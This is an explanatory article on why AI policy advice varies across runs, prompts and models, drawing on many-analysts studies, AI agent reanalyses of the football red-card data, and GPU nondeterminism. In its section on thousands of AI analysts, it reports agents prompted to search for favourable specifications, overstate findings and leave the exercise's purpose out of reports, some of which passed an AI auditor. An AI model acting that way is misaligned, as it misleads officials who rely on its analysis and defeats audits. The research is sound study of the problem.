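# How much AI policy advice varies across samples, prompts and models

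## Where variation in AI policy advice comes from

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that write text in reply to a written request, or prompt. Policymakers now ask chatbots whether a government should adopt a plan and what the evidence for it shows. The answers vary for three reasons.

Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether undocumented migrants who have worked in the country for five years should be able to apply for legal residence. The chatbot says they should, but when the official pastes the same question into a new conversation, it says they should not. Each reply is a run, meaning one complete answer or analysis that a model produces from one prompt. Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt are sampling variation. The official then changes only "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants".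 If the new wording changes the recommendation, that is prompt sensitivity, which also covers the effects of the order of the material and the framing around it. If the official gives the original prompt to another company's model, any difference caused by the change of model is between-model variation. With only one answer from each attempt, the official cannot tell these apart, because sampling variation also affects comparisons between prompts and between models.

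Researchers have measured how much answers vary across prompts, samples and models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters and asked it twice which party each should vote for. About 85% of the voters got the same party both times. The eight models tested in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) were unanimous on 53 of 119 positions, and on one of the questionnaires, answers varied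 less between runs of any one model than between models.

The largest source of variation depends on the measure used. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the prompt for 36% and sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas in the same replies, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variance and sampling for 34%. Since the shares changed this much between two measures of the same replies, it would be rash to assume that a ranking of the three sources from this task also holds for policy advice.

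### Who asks for the advice

Both chambers of the US Congress allow members and staff to use chatbots for official work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid. Representative Mike Flood, while working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes, and one Republican aide writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. Some Kansas legislators use chatbots to summarise bills before a vote and to get background on unfamiliar issues, according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a poll in March 2026 use AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).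 Cardona-Gómez surveyed 42 advisers at the Mexico City Congress and found that half used AI for tasks such as synthesising documents and preparatory drafting, though the advisers objected to leaving final legal text to it unsupervised.

Ministers' use of chatbots is harder to establish. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. Yet when the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request, his ministry replied that he had used none in his capacity as minister. AlgorithmWatch describes the contradiction in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* In Britain, the reply to a similar request said that the AI minister and the technology secretary had not used chatbots for ministerial business, as Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT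 for ministerial business* (2026) reported. The German case is a reason to read such answers narrowly. Among British officials more generally, a quarter of those who answered the 2025 staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Dunton (2026) in *People Survey 2025*. That figure covers every kind of work, however, and almost nobody outside government has seen the prompts that officials write.

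### How one prompt gives several answers

An LLM writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If a model gives "adopt" a 70% probability and "reject" 30% after the words "The government should", about three runs in ten will draw "reject" (a real distribution covers many thousands of tokens). Because each later step depends on the text so far, a run that draws "reject" will usually go on to give reasons for rejecting. Many current models write out pages of working before they answer, so runs may diverge well before the recommendation.

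*AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that most of the variation in a model's household finance advice arose when the model wrote the advice. The model first wrote advice in words, then translated it into figures for how much to spend and how much to hold in shares. Repeating only the translation five times, on the same written advice, produced at the median about a tenth as much variation in the figures for spending, and a quarter as much in the figures for shares, as repeating the whole process.

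Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the example above stays at 70 to 30. At 0.5 it becomes 84 to 16, and at 2 it becomes 60 to 40. As the temperature approaches zero, the software ends up always taking the most probable token, though details of how the hardware carries out the arithmetic can still produce different answers. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, lets users run one prompt at six temperatures from 0 to 2. At the top of that range, quite unlikely words begin to appear in the text.

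A low temperature makes advice more repeatable, but it also hides how likely the model was to give a different answer. An official who runs the example at temperature zero should see "adopt" every time and would not learn that the model's probabilities were 70 to 30. Users also can't always choose the temperature. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested six models as advisers on Romanian legislation. They set the temperature to 0.3 where they could, but OpenAI's GPT-5 models did not accept the setting.

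A model's random draws come from a formula that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed with the same settings should reproduce the same draws, and a new seed gives a new run. Researchers can use this to separate variation across samples, prompts and models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured the first by putting each question to a model under ten seeds with the wording fixed, and the second by using 30 wordings at temperature zero. It measured the third by the differences between the models' average answers. Where a model refused to answer, it recorded the variation as undefined, because repeated refusals would otherwise have looked like perfect stability.

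### Recommendations and analyses

AI policy advice takes two forms. The first is a direct recommendation, such as to adopt a plan, reject it or wait. The second is an analysis that someone else will base a policy on. For an analysis, the model is given a dataset or a set of documents and summarizes what they show, often as an estimate of how much a policy changes some outcome.

A user can see an AI's recommendation change by asking twice, but variation in its analysis is harder to see because it comes from choices made along the way, such as which observations to drop, which other influences to adjust for and which statistical test to run. Two runs can both calculate correctly and still report different effects. Analysing documents raises the same difficulty. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge tested four methods of reading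 documents with language models on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods. Officials have to make that choice, and it shapes the evidence they later act on.

Asking a model what the evidence supports does not prevent the wording of the prompt from changing its answer. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules and the other from the office of a centre-right politician who was worried about the burden on firms. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supports. In the first reply, the model judged the case for strong regulation better supported; in the second, it judged the case for caution better supported. It expressed medium confidence both times. Someone who received only one of these replies would have taken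 it for a finding. The emails differed in both the names and the worries they voiced, so the test does not show which difference changed the answer, and similar changes had no such effect in other tests.

### When variation matters

Variation in AI policy advice is decision-relevant when it is large enough to change which option a decision-maker would choose, which also depends on where the estimates fall relative to the threshold for the decision. Suppose a ministry will fund a training scheme if it raises employment at all, and it has ten runs of a model estimate the effect. If the estimates range from 2% to 6%, the ministry would fund the scheme whichever run it read. If they range from -1% to 1%, they are closer together, but the decision depends on which run the ministry reads. Now suppose the ministry will fund the scheme only if the effect is above 4%, the point at which the scheme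 pays for itself. The decision then depends on the run when the estimates range from 2% to 6%, and the ministry would reject the scheme on any estimate from -1% to 1%.

For recommendations, the simplest measure is the flip rate, which is the share of runs whose recommendation differs from the most common one. If the recommendation is "adopt" in 14 of 20 runs, "reject" in five and "postpone" in one, the flip rate is 1 − 14/20, or 30%. It is zero when all runs agree, and can be at most 50% with two options or two-thirds with three.

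*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) applied this measure to models judging which of two answers to a question was better. Two small, older OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but few pairs were close to it. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, around a third of the pairs never flipped, and the highest rate was 56%. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and when the models scored them separately, the average gap was under 0.4 points out of ten. Models would probably be similarly inconsistent when choosing between policy options that are hard to separate, which are the ones people tend to want advice on.

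The flip rate can overstate how much advice varies in practice. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions about healthcare ten times each. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, which amounts to flip rates of 16% to 37%. The answers were points on a five- or seven-point scale, so a move of a single step counts as a flip even where no decision would change.

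Two runs disagree more often than a single run departs from the usual answer, because either run may be the one that departs. If one run in ten departs from the usual answer to a yes-or-no question, the flip rate is 10%, but two runs will disagree 18% of the time. Among German voters, 15% got a different party on the second attempt, which would imply a flip rate of about 8% if all voters were alike. Yagubyan's results suggest that they are not. Some probably got the same party every time, while others were close to a toss-up.

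On some tasks, a model's answers hardly vary from one run to the next. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variance was between cases rather than between repeats of the same case.

### Consistency and correctness

A model can give the same wrong answer each time it is asked. The three small models in *Wavering Oracles* (2026) gave the same answer in all three attempts on more than 99% of questions, including questions they got wrong. Asking a different model is a better check, but models can share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent opinions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three LLMs on 84 items that another model had graded incorrectly, with high confidence, against written criteria. Of the 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected.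 One explanation is that the written criteria clearly supported a different answer from the reference label, so every model that read them gave that answer.

The German voting study shows the same thing across a whole electorate. Although 15% of individual voters got a different recommendation on the second run, the overall distribution across parties barely changed. Atkinson and Saproza compared this distribution with the results of a conventional matching formula, which weights each voter's distance from each party by how much the voter cares about the issue. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and almost never recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties. The formula covers only three issues and is not a final authority on how anyone should vote. Still, repeating the runs could not have revealed this gap, because it appeared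 in each of them.

### When several answers are defensible

Whether a training scheme raises employment is a question of fact, even if the data cannot settle it. Deciding whether the state should pay for the scheme also requires weighing taxpayers' interests against trainees'. Reasonable people weigh these differently, so two models can disagree about funding without either being mistaken. The models may even vary too little. On the questionnaire in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, the eight models differed from one another less than the 5,171 people in a comparison sample did.

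Advice on such a question should change when the asker's stated values change. A voting adviser that recommended the same party to every German, for example, would be useless. The harder cases are those where the asker did not mean to state a value. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that telling a model the user was liberal or conservative moved its answers towards the user's side, which some users may want. But using the phrase "illegal immigrants" had a similar effect, and an official might have copied that phrase from a statute. The researchers acknowledge that the paired terms they tested are not strict synonyms and that each carries its own assumptions, so some movement may be a fair response to what the words imply. Sampling variation cannot be justified this way, because the prompt has not changed. When it determines which of several defensible answers an official sees, the official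 gets one confidently argued position and no sign that another run would have argued for a different one.

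## Red cards in football: 29 human teams, then thousands of AI analyses

When two runs of a model analyse the same data and report different effects, the model may be at fault, or the data may support more than one reasonable answer. One way to find out is a many-analysts study, in which people independently answer the same question from the same data, so differences between their results come from their choices. The best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance would not easily explain, and nine did not.

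A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match and leaves the team a player short. Referees give red cards for offences such as a violent tackle or spitting at an opponent. They often have to judge whether a foul was deliberate, so bias can affect the decision.

### The data and the seven stages

The organisers obtained records from a sports statistics company on 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and on all 3,147 referees those players had met in their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows paired one player with one referee and gave the number of matches they had shared and the number of red cards the player had received. The data also included the player's position, height, weight, club and league. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone on a five-point scale from photographs, which were available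 for 1,586 of the players. The organisers converted the scores to run from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark).

Building this dataset was the first of seven stages, and recruiting analysts was the second. Seventy-seven researchers expressed interest, and 61 analysts in 29 teams completed the project. In the third stage, each team chose its own method and analysed the data alone. The teams then read and commented on descriptions of one another's methods, with the results removed. In the fifth stage, they could revise their approach before submitting a final analysis. They saw and debated everyone's results only after submitting it, and the debate led to some further analyses. In the last stage, analysts who knew a particular technique looked for specific flaws in the work of teams that had used it. The seven stages took 20 months.

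### Twenty-nine estimates

The teams' results are easiest to compare as odds ratios, which here are the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. The odds are the probability of getting a red card divided by the probability of not getting one. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.31 means the odds are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players. The 29 estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If the lightest-skinned players receive a red card in 4 of every 1,000 appearances, the median estimate implies about 5.2 red cards per 1,000 appearances for the darkest-skinned players, the lowest estimate 3.6 and the highest 11.6.

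That range makes the teams look further apart than most of them were. The highest estimate had a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.11 to 78.66, so that team learned almost nothing about the size of the effect. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates lay between 0.89 and 1.48. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) pooled the results, giving less weight to imprecise ones, and got an odds ratio of 1.24. It estimated the standard deviation between analysts at 0.13 on a logarithmic scale. If analysts' results follow a bell curve on that scale, about 95% of them would fall between 0.96 and 1.60, ignoring the imprecision of each estimate.

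Whether a team found a significant effect did not depend only on the size of its estimate. Two teams estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but one had a confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.57 and so a significant result, while the other's interval ran from 0.77 to 2.13 and included 1. The team with the highest estimate was among the nine without a significant result. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Most of the nine had therefore failed to rule out chance, which is a weaker conclusion than that referees are fair.

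If a league would pay for referee training on any significant result, nine of the 29 teams' analyses would have led it not to pay, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 31%. If it would pay only when the estimated odds of a red card were at least a third higher for the darkest-skinned players, 13 estimates would meet that threshold and 16 would not, so the equivalent flip rate would rise to 45%. Silberzahn and colleagues argue that policymakers may need closer agreement on the size of an effect than scientists do, because policymakers have to weigh a measure's benefits against its costs, while the direction of an effect is often enough for building a theory.

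### Why the teams disagreed

The teams differed most visibly in their covariates, the other factors that an analyst holds constant when comparing players. A team might compare defenders only with defenders, in case defenders commit more serious fouls. The 29 teams used 21 combinations of covariates. All took account of the number of matches, but the only other covariate that more than half used was the player's position. Beyond the number of matches, three teams used no covariates and one used seven.

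The teams also chose different statistical models. Eleven of the 15 teams that used logistic models, which are designed for yes-or-no outcomes, found a significant effect, compared with three of the six that used linear models. Teams differed in how they handled the same players and referees appearing in many rows, which means the rows are not independent evidence. Twelve of the 15 teams that modelled differences between individual players or referees found a significant effect, compared with four of the eight that instead widened their margins of error using clustered standard errors. These groups are small, and each team made all its choices together, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any one choice.

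The analysts' prior beliefs and expertise explained little of the variation in their estimates. Before seeing the data, team leaders rated how likely they thought it was that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. The correlation between these ratings and the teams' final estimates was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of 29. The correlation had risen to 0.43 by the time teams submitted their final reports, which suggests that leaders had changed their minds in response to their results. Teams with more statistical expertise found a significant effect somewhat more often (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied about as much as the other teams'. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for methods that other analysts had rated highly and 1.28 for the rest.

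Whether to use a player's club or league as a covariate remained in dispute to the end. The dataset gave each player's club and league at the time of collection, but the red cards came from the player's whole career. Ten teams had used club or league as a covariate, which may be why some of them found no significant effect. The organisers asked these teams to repeat their analyses without the two variables, then let each decide which version to submit. Molden, a co-author, objected that 150 to 200 players per league change clubs or leagues every year, so using these variables was a mistake and not a defensible choice. If he was right, part of the spread in the teams' results came from an error that several rounds of expert review had failed to remove.

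### What the design can and cannot show

The football project gave every team the same data, question, outcome and measure of skin tone. The teams chose which rows to drop, which covariates to use, which model to fit and how to test the result. Since they all had the same players and referees, the spread in their results cannot come from sampling different matches. The spread is therefore different from the ordinary margin of error, which describes how much an estimate would change with a new sample.

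The design cannot show which team was right or whether referees are biased. The data record an association between skin tone and red cards but do not establish its cause. Dark-skinned players might differ from others in some aspect of play that the dataset does not record. When the project ended, 78% of the analysts agreed that the effect was positive and its mechanism unknown. Even unanimous agreement would not have settled the cause, because every team's analysis had the same gap in its data.

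*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) sets out ten practices developed with a panel of methodology experts. Organisers should provide the data and the question without revealing which analysis they prefer or what they expect to find. Analysts should not discuss their analyses with one another until all have submitted their initial reports. The football teams worked this way in the first round, but the published estimates come from the second, after the teams had read about one another's methods, which should, if anything, have brought their results closer together.

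Under the guidance, the number of analysts needed depends on the purpose. One extra analyst can be enough to show that a conclusion is fragile. For example, two articles in the journal *Surgery* used the same dataset to study whether a retrieval bag reduces infections in keyhole appendix removal. One found that it did and the other that it did not. Measuring how widely results vary takes many more analysts, just as an opinion poll needs more than a handful of respondents.

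An analyst working alone can draw a specification curve instead, as Silberzahn and colleagues recommend. A specification is one full set of analytic choices, covering data, variables, model and test. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest. A grid underneath usually marks which options produced each estimate, so a reader can see, for example, whether all the low estimates share a covariate. The analyst can then calculate how likely so many significant results would be if there were no effect. The number of specifications grows quickly, from 16 for four choices with two options each to 1,024 for ten such choices.

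A specification curve gives every listed combination equal weight, including some that hardly anyone would use, and it omits options the analyst did not think of. A many-analysts study covers fewer combinations, but they are the ones people actually choose.

### One hundred published studies

The football data might be an unusually difficult case. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many colleagues examined how common such disagreement is, using a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, balanced across fields. They picked one claim from each study and gave it to at least five analysts, along with the original data and article. In all, 457 analysts did 504 reanalyses.

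To compare results across different studies, Aczel and colleagues converted as many as they could into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, a teaching method that raises the average by 20 points has a d of 0.20. They decided in advance to count two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other, or five points on that exam. By this standard, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original effect. When they widened the tolerance to 0.20, the share rose to 57%, but that tolerance is generous because it is nearly half the median effect in the original studies, 0.43.

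The analysts agreed much more often on the conclusion than on the size of the effect. They reached the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. They could run as many analyses as they liked before giving a single conclusion. In a separate task, they had to produce one estimate of the effect's size. These estimates varied widely, even though the organisers sometimes told analysts which data or measure to use so that their estimates would be comparable with the original.

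Two analysts who find effects of 0.2 and 0.6 can both conclude that a training scheme helps, so analysts can agree on a conclusion more easily than on a size. The 74% is therefore the relevant figure for a ministry that needs to know only whether the scheme helps. The much lower agreement on size matters more to a ministry that needs the effect to be above some higher minimum. That ministry should also allow for the effect being somewhat smaller than first reported, because the median was 0.43 in the original studies and 0.35 in the reanalyses. The original authors may have leaned towards larger effects, the new analysts towards smaller ones, or both.

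The disagreement was also uneven. If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, groups of five would unanimously uphold about 22 claims in 100. Instead, all the analysts upheld the original conclusion for 34 claims, and more than half of them did so for 80. Some claims therefore held up under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depended heavily on who did the work. Aczel and colleagues found that 44% of effect sizes from reanalyses of experiments fell within the narrow tolerance, against 28% for observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Much of the evidence that governments rely on is observational.

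These figures could err in either direction. The analysts had read the original articles, which may have drawn them towards the published method, but some may have wanted to find something new. The sample left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose results could not be reproduced by following the published method. The findings are easy to exaggerate. The announcement from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), described the analysts' conclusions as "completely different from those of the original researchers", but also reported that most reanalyses had confirmed the main claims.

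### Thousands of AI analysts

Running a model hundreds of times is faster and cheaper than recruiting hundreds of analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents, programs in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. Each agent received a dataset and a hypothesis and had up to an hour to produce a report, including a verdict on whether its analysis supported the hypothesis. The study used four models released in 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

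The agents worked on three datasets. The first was the football data, whose published result is so famous that a model may have learned it in training. In early trials, some agents did recall published findings instead of analysing the data. The second dataset came from a recent experiment by METR, a research organisation, on whether programmers work faster or slower when they can use AI. The third came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys. The agents used it to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match the ideology they profess.

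Bertran and colleagues also used prompts to give the agents five different personas. The standard persona was an expert statistician with no stated view. The negative persona suspected the hypothesis was false, and the positive one was already convinced it was true. The other two included instructions to search through many specifications, prefer methods that strengthened the case, and present the most supportive analysis the agent could defend.

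A separate AI auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It looked for invented results, analyses that estimated the wrong quantity, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

| Persona | What the prompt added | Runs the audit excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
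| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but make support the overriding goal and leave the exercise's purpose out of the report | 57% |

Even the runs that passed produced different estimates. Bertran and colleagues drew a specification curve for each dataset, in which each run was one specification. On the voter surveys, the estimates ran from negative to positive, so agents with the same data and hypothesis disagreed about the direction of the effect as well as its size. The grid under the curve shows that these differences came from choices such as how many covariates to include and whether to combine surveys from different years. The human football teams had disagreed about similar choices.

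The persona had a large effect on the verdict. Switching from the negative persona to the strong confirmation-seeking one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the voter surveys and 66 points on the programming experiment, with the football data in between. The choice of model also mattered, especially for the football data and the programming experiment, where models with the same persona could differ substantially.

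Merely stating a belief had little effect. Support was only modestly higher with the positive persona than with the negative one, and on the football and programming data the p-values under these two personas were hard to tell apart from those under the standard one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. The human team leaders' initial beliefs were likewise only weakly linked to their estimates, and Bertran and colleagues note that a later many-analysts study, on immigration, also found only a weak link.

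An official who tells a model "I expect this scheme to work" is roughly like the positive persona, and the results suggest this remark alone would do limited damage to an analysis. Asking a model to find evidence that the scheme works is riskier. Bertran and colleagues compare such a request to the confirmation-seeking persona, but their prompt was far more aggressive than most officials' requests. In about a page, they ruled out the usual safeguards against overfitting and told the agent to use tests for an effect in one direction only. An ordinary leading request probably has an effect somewhere between those of the two personas, but the experiment did not measure it.

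The audit reduced the effect of the personas but didn't eliminate it. It excluded more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, often because the agent had searched for a favourable specification or overstated its findings. With the other three personas, removing the failed runs barely changed the share that supported the hypothesis. But 43% of the runs with the most extreme persona passed, even though the auditor could read their whole record. Some of these agents may have produced sound analyses despite their instructions. Others had probably chosen among defensible specifications in a way that looks acceptable to a reader who sees only the final choice.

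The same problem arises without any special prompt if someone runs an ordinary analysis repeatedly and keeps only the result they like. If each run has a 30% chance of supporting a policy, someone who runs the analysis ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one supportive report. A reader who sees only that report would have no reason to suspect that the others exist.

Another comparison on the football data suggests that AI and human analysts can reach similar overall verdicts but disagree in different ways. For *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), three data scientists scored the 29 original human reports by how strongly each supported a yes to the research question. Counting scores above 50 as a yes, 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the AI analyses supported that answer. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, but the AI scores formed two tight clusters, one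 around 70 and the other around 40. An official who read two or three AI reports from the same cluster could easily think the evidence was more settled than it is.

### Vague questions and poor analyses

Some of this spread may come from the wording of the question. "Are dark-skinned players more likely to receive red cards?" can be read as a request for a simple comparison of the two groups, or as a question about bias, which requires comparing players who are alike in position and other relevant respects. The three analysis teams that added no covariates came closer to answering the first version, and most of the others the second. Analysts who answer different questions should get different results, and a clearer question would remove that part of the spread. Aczel and colleagues think ambiguity plausibly contributed to their own results, but they could not test its effect in a controlled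 way.

Bertran and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by telling every agent which quantity to estimate. For the football data, it was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, after adjusting for other factors. All the agents therefore had to report a difference in probabilities rather than, say, an odds ratio, but their estimates still varied. The instruction left open which factors to adjust for, so it did not fully settle whether the question was about bias. The programming experiment is a better test because its researchers decided at random when programmers could use AI, so the choice of covariates should mainly affect how precise the estimate is. The agents' results varied on that dataset too, so an ambiguous question probably doesn't explain all of the spread.

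Poor analysis is a second possible explanation, and it accounts for some of the variation. A third of the AI runs failed the audit, but the remaining runs still disagreed, just as the human teams' estimates varied as much among highly rated methods as among the rest. The audit itself may be biased, because the auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models it was judging. That model's analyses had the lowest exclusion rate, 18%, compared with 48% for the worst-performing model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst of the four, or the auditor may have been lenient towards work that resembled its own. In under 1% of analyses, agents also got the direction of their own result wrong. The auditor did not reliably detect these errors, so Bertran and colleagues corrected the verdicts with a separate rule.

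The wide spread in the main experiment seems to come mostly from the large, visible choices that a written specification records. The most direct evidence is a test that removed most of those choices. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the specification of one of the original football teams, Pope and Pope, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents still had to settle details that the team's report did not cover. Their estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and none of the details they settled changed the conclusion. But this tested only one team's specification, and others may leave more important details unstated.

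In *Code availability is not enough*, Zhang and Peng (2026) extended the idea to the other football teams. They had a model turn a simplified version of each team's report into a list of decisions, write code to carry them out, and run it. They then compared the result with the team's published estimate. The two matched for most teams, even though the teams had analysed the same dataset and published odds ratios on both sides of 1.

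An official who wants a more repeatable analysis can therefore write down the covariates, the exclusions and the test before running the model. This will narrow the spread of results, but it will not show that the specification is right. Agents that followed a different human team's specification would probably have clustered just as tightly around a different number.

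## The same prompt run again

Specifying the steps of an analysis reduces the variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the same five-step data analysis and ran each prompt ten times with the same settings. The runs often produced different tables, and a few pointed to a different conclusion.

### Appointments in New Brunswick

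The data were 3,718 appointments to 43 public organisations in the Canadian province of New Brunswick between 2013 and 2024. They had the ordinary flaws of administrative records, such as inconsistent names and missing values. Cui and Alexander wanted to know how the rate of reappointment differs between departments and changes over time. Each model had to write computer code for five steps:

1. Combine the 12 yearly files.
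2. Mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person already appears in the same position at the same organisation.
3. Calculate the reappointment rate for each organisation in each year.
4. Fit a straight line to test whether the reappointment rate rises or falls with the number of appointments.
5. Plot the result.

The prompts described these steps much as a manager might brief a junior analyst, so they left some details open. One version of the prompt gave all five steps at once, and the other gave them one at a time. Six models, two versions and four temperatures made 48 combinations, which were run ten times each for a total of 480 runs. Only 42 of the combinations were distinct, because GPT-5-mini does not accept a temperature setting.

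Cui and Alexander compared each run with an analysis done by a person. They counted a table as agreeing only if it was identical after rounding, so a single extra row made it fail. Agreement was lowest at the second and third steps, where the code identified reappointments and calculated rates, and tended to be higher for the regression. The plots also scored well, but only because the test checked that an image file existed, not what it showed.

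The exact-match test makes the runs look worse than they were. Many of the reappointment rates for individual organisations and years matched the human figures or came close. Where they differed, the models' rates were almost always lower.

Cui and Alexander measured sampling variation by finding the most common output of the ten runs at each step and calculating the share of runs that matched it. That share is one minus the flip rate, applied to a whole table instead of a recommendation. For some combinations, the runs did not all match even at temperature zero.

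### Where the runs diverged

Most of the differences arose during data preparation. Some models left out files or read the years differently. Others sorted the records differently, which changed the number of reappointments. For example, a person may have two records for the same post in the same year, with only one marked as a reappointment in the original data. The code marks whichever record comes second as a reappointment, so it counts one reappointment if the originally marked record comes second and two if it comes first.

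Missing values had a similar effect. About 1.5% of the records, or roughly 56, did not name an organisation, so the regression uses different rows depending on whether the code keeps or drops them.

These choices produced distinct clusters of estimates. The slope of the fitted line varied in size and direction, but in most runs it was tiny compared with its margin of error, so a change of direction meant little. An official who asked whether the number of appointments was related to the reappointment rate would usually have heard that there was no clear relationship. But a few of the single-prompt combinations produced results that an analyst could have reported as statistically significant. Cui and Alexander report that some estimates led to different conclusions even at temperature zero.

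Some runs failed outright. Google's Gemini Flash 3 finished every run when it received all the steps in one prompt, but none when it received them one at a time, because its code for the second step looked for a file in the wrong place. Unlike the agents that analysed the football data, the models in this study could not run their code and correct it. An agent would probably have noticed a missing file, but it would have had less reason to notice an unusual sorting order, because code that sorts records differently still runs without an error message.

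The study covers one task and one dataset. The human analysis was only one of several defensible ones, so Cui and Alexander describe the models' results as different from the human results but not necessarily wrong.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. One reason it may not is that computers round numbers, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale.

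A model's probabilities depend on many long sums. The chips that run models, called GPUs, split these sums into parts and work on the parts at the same time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the common explanation for varying answers, that the parts finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete. The company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time. But when it processed one row of numbers alone and then as part of a group of 2,048, the results for that row differed because the software split the sums differently.

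Commercial services process requests in batches to use their GPUs efficiently, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size can change how the model's calculations are rounded, so two identical prompts sent an hour apart can go through slightly different arithmetic. Users can't see or control this. The content of other users' prompts doesn't affect the answer.

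The change is usually too small to matter, but it can alter which token the model picks when two are close in probability. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a model began two answers to the same question identically and then chose different words. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model chose the most probable word each time, as it should at temperature zero, and the two texts could differ from there on.

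*The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab also sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open-weight model from Alibaba and received 80 different outputs. The first 102 tokens were the same in every output. Two outputs count as different if their wording differs at all, even if they give the same answer.

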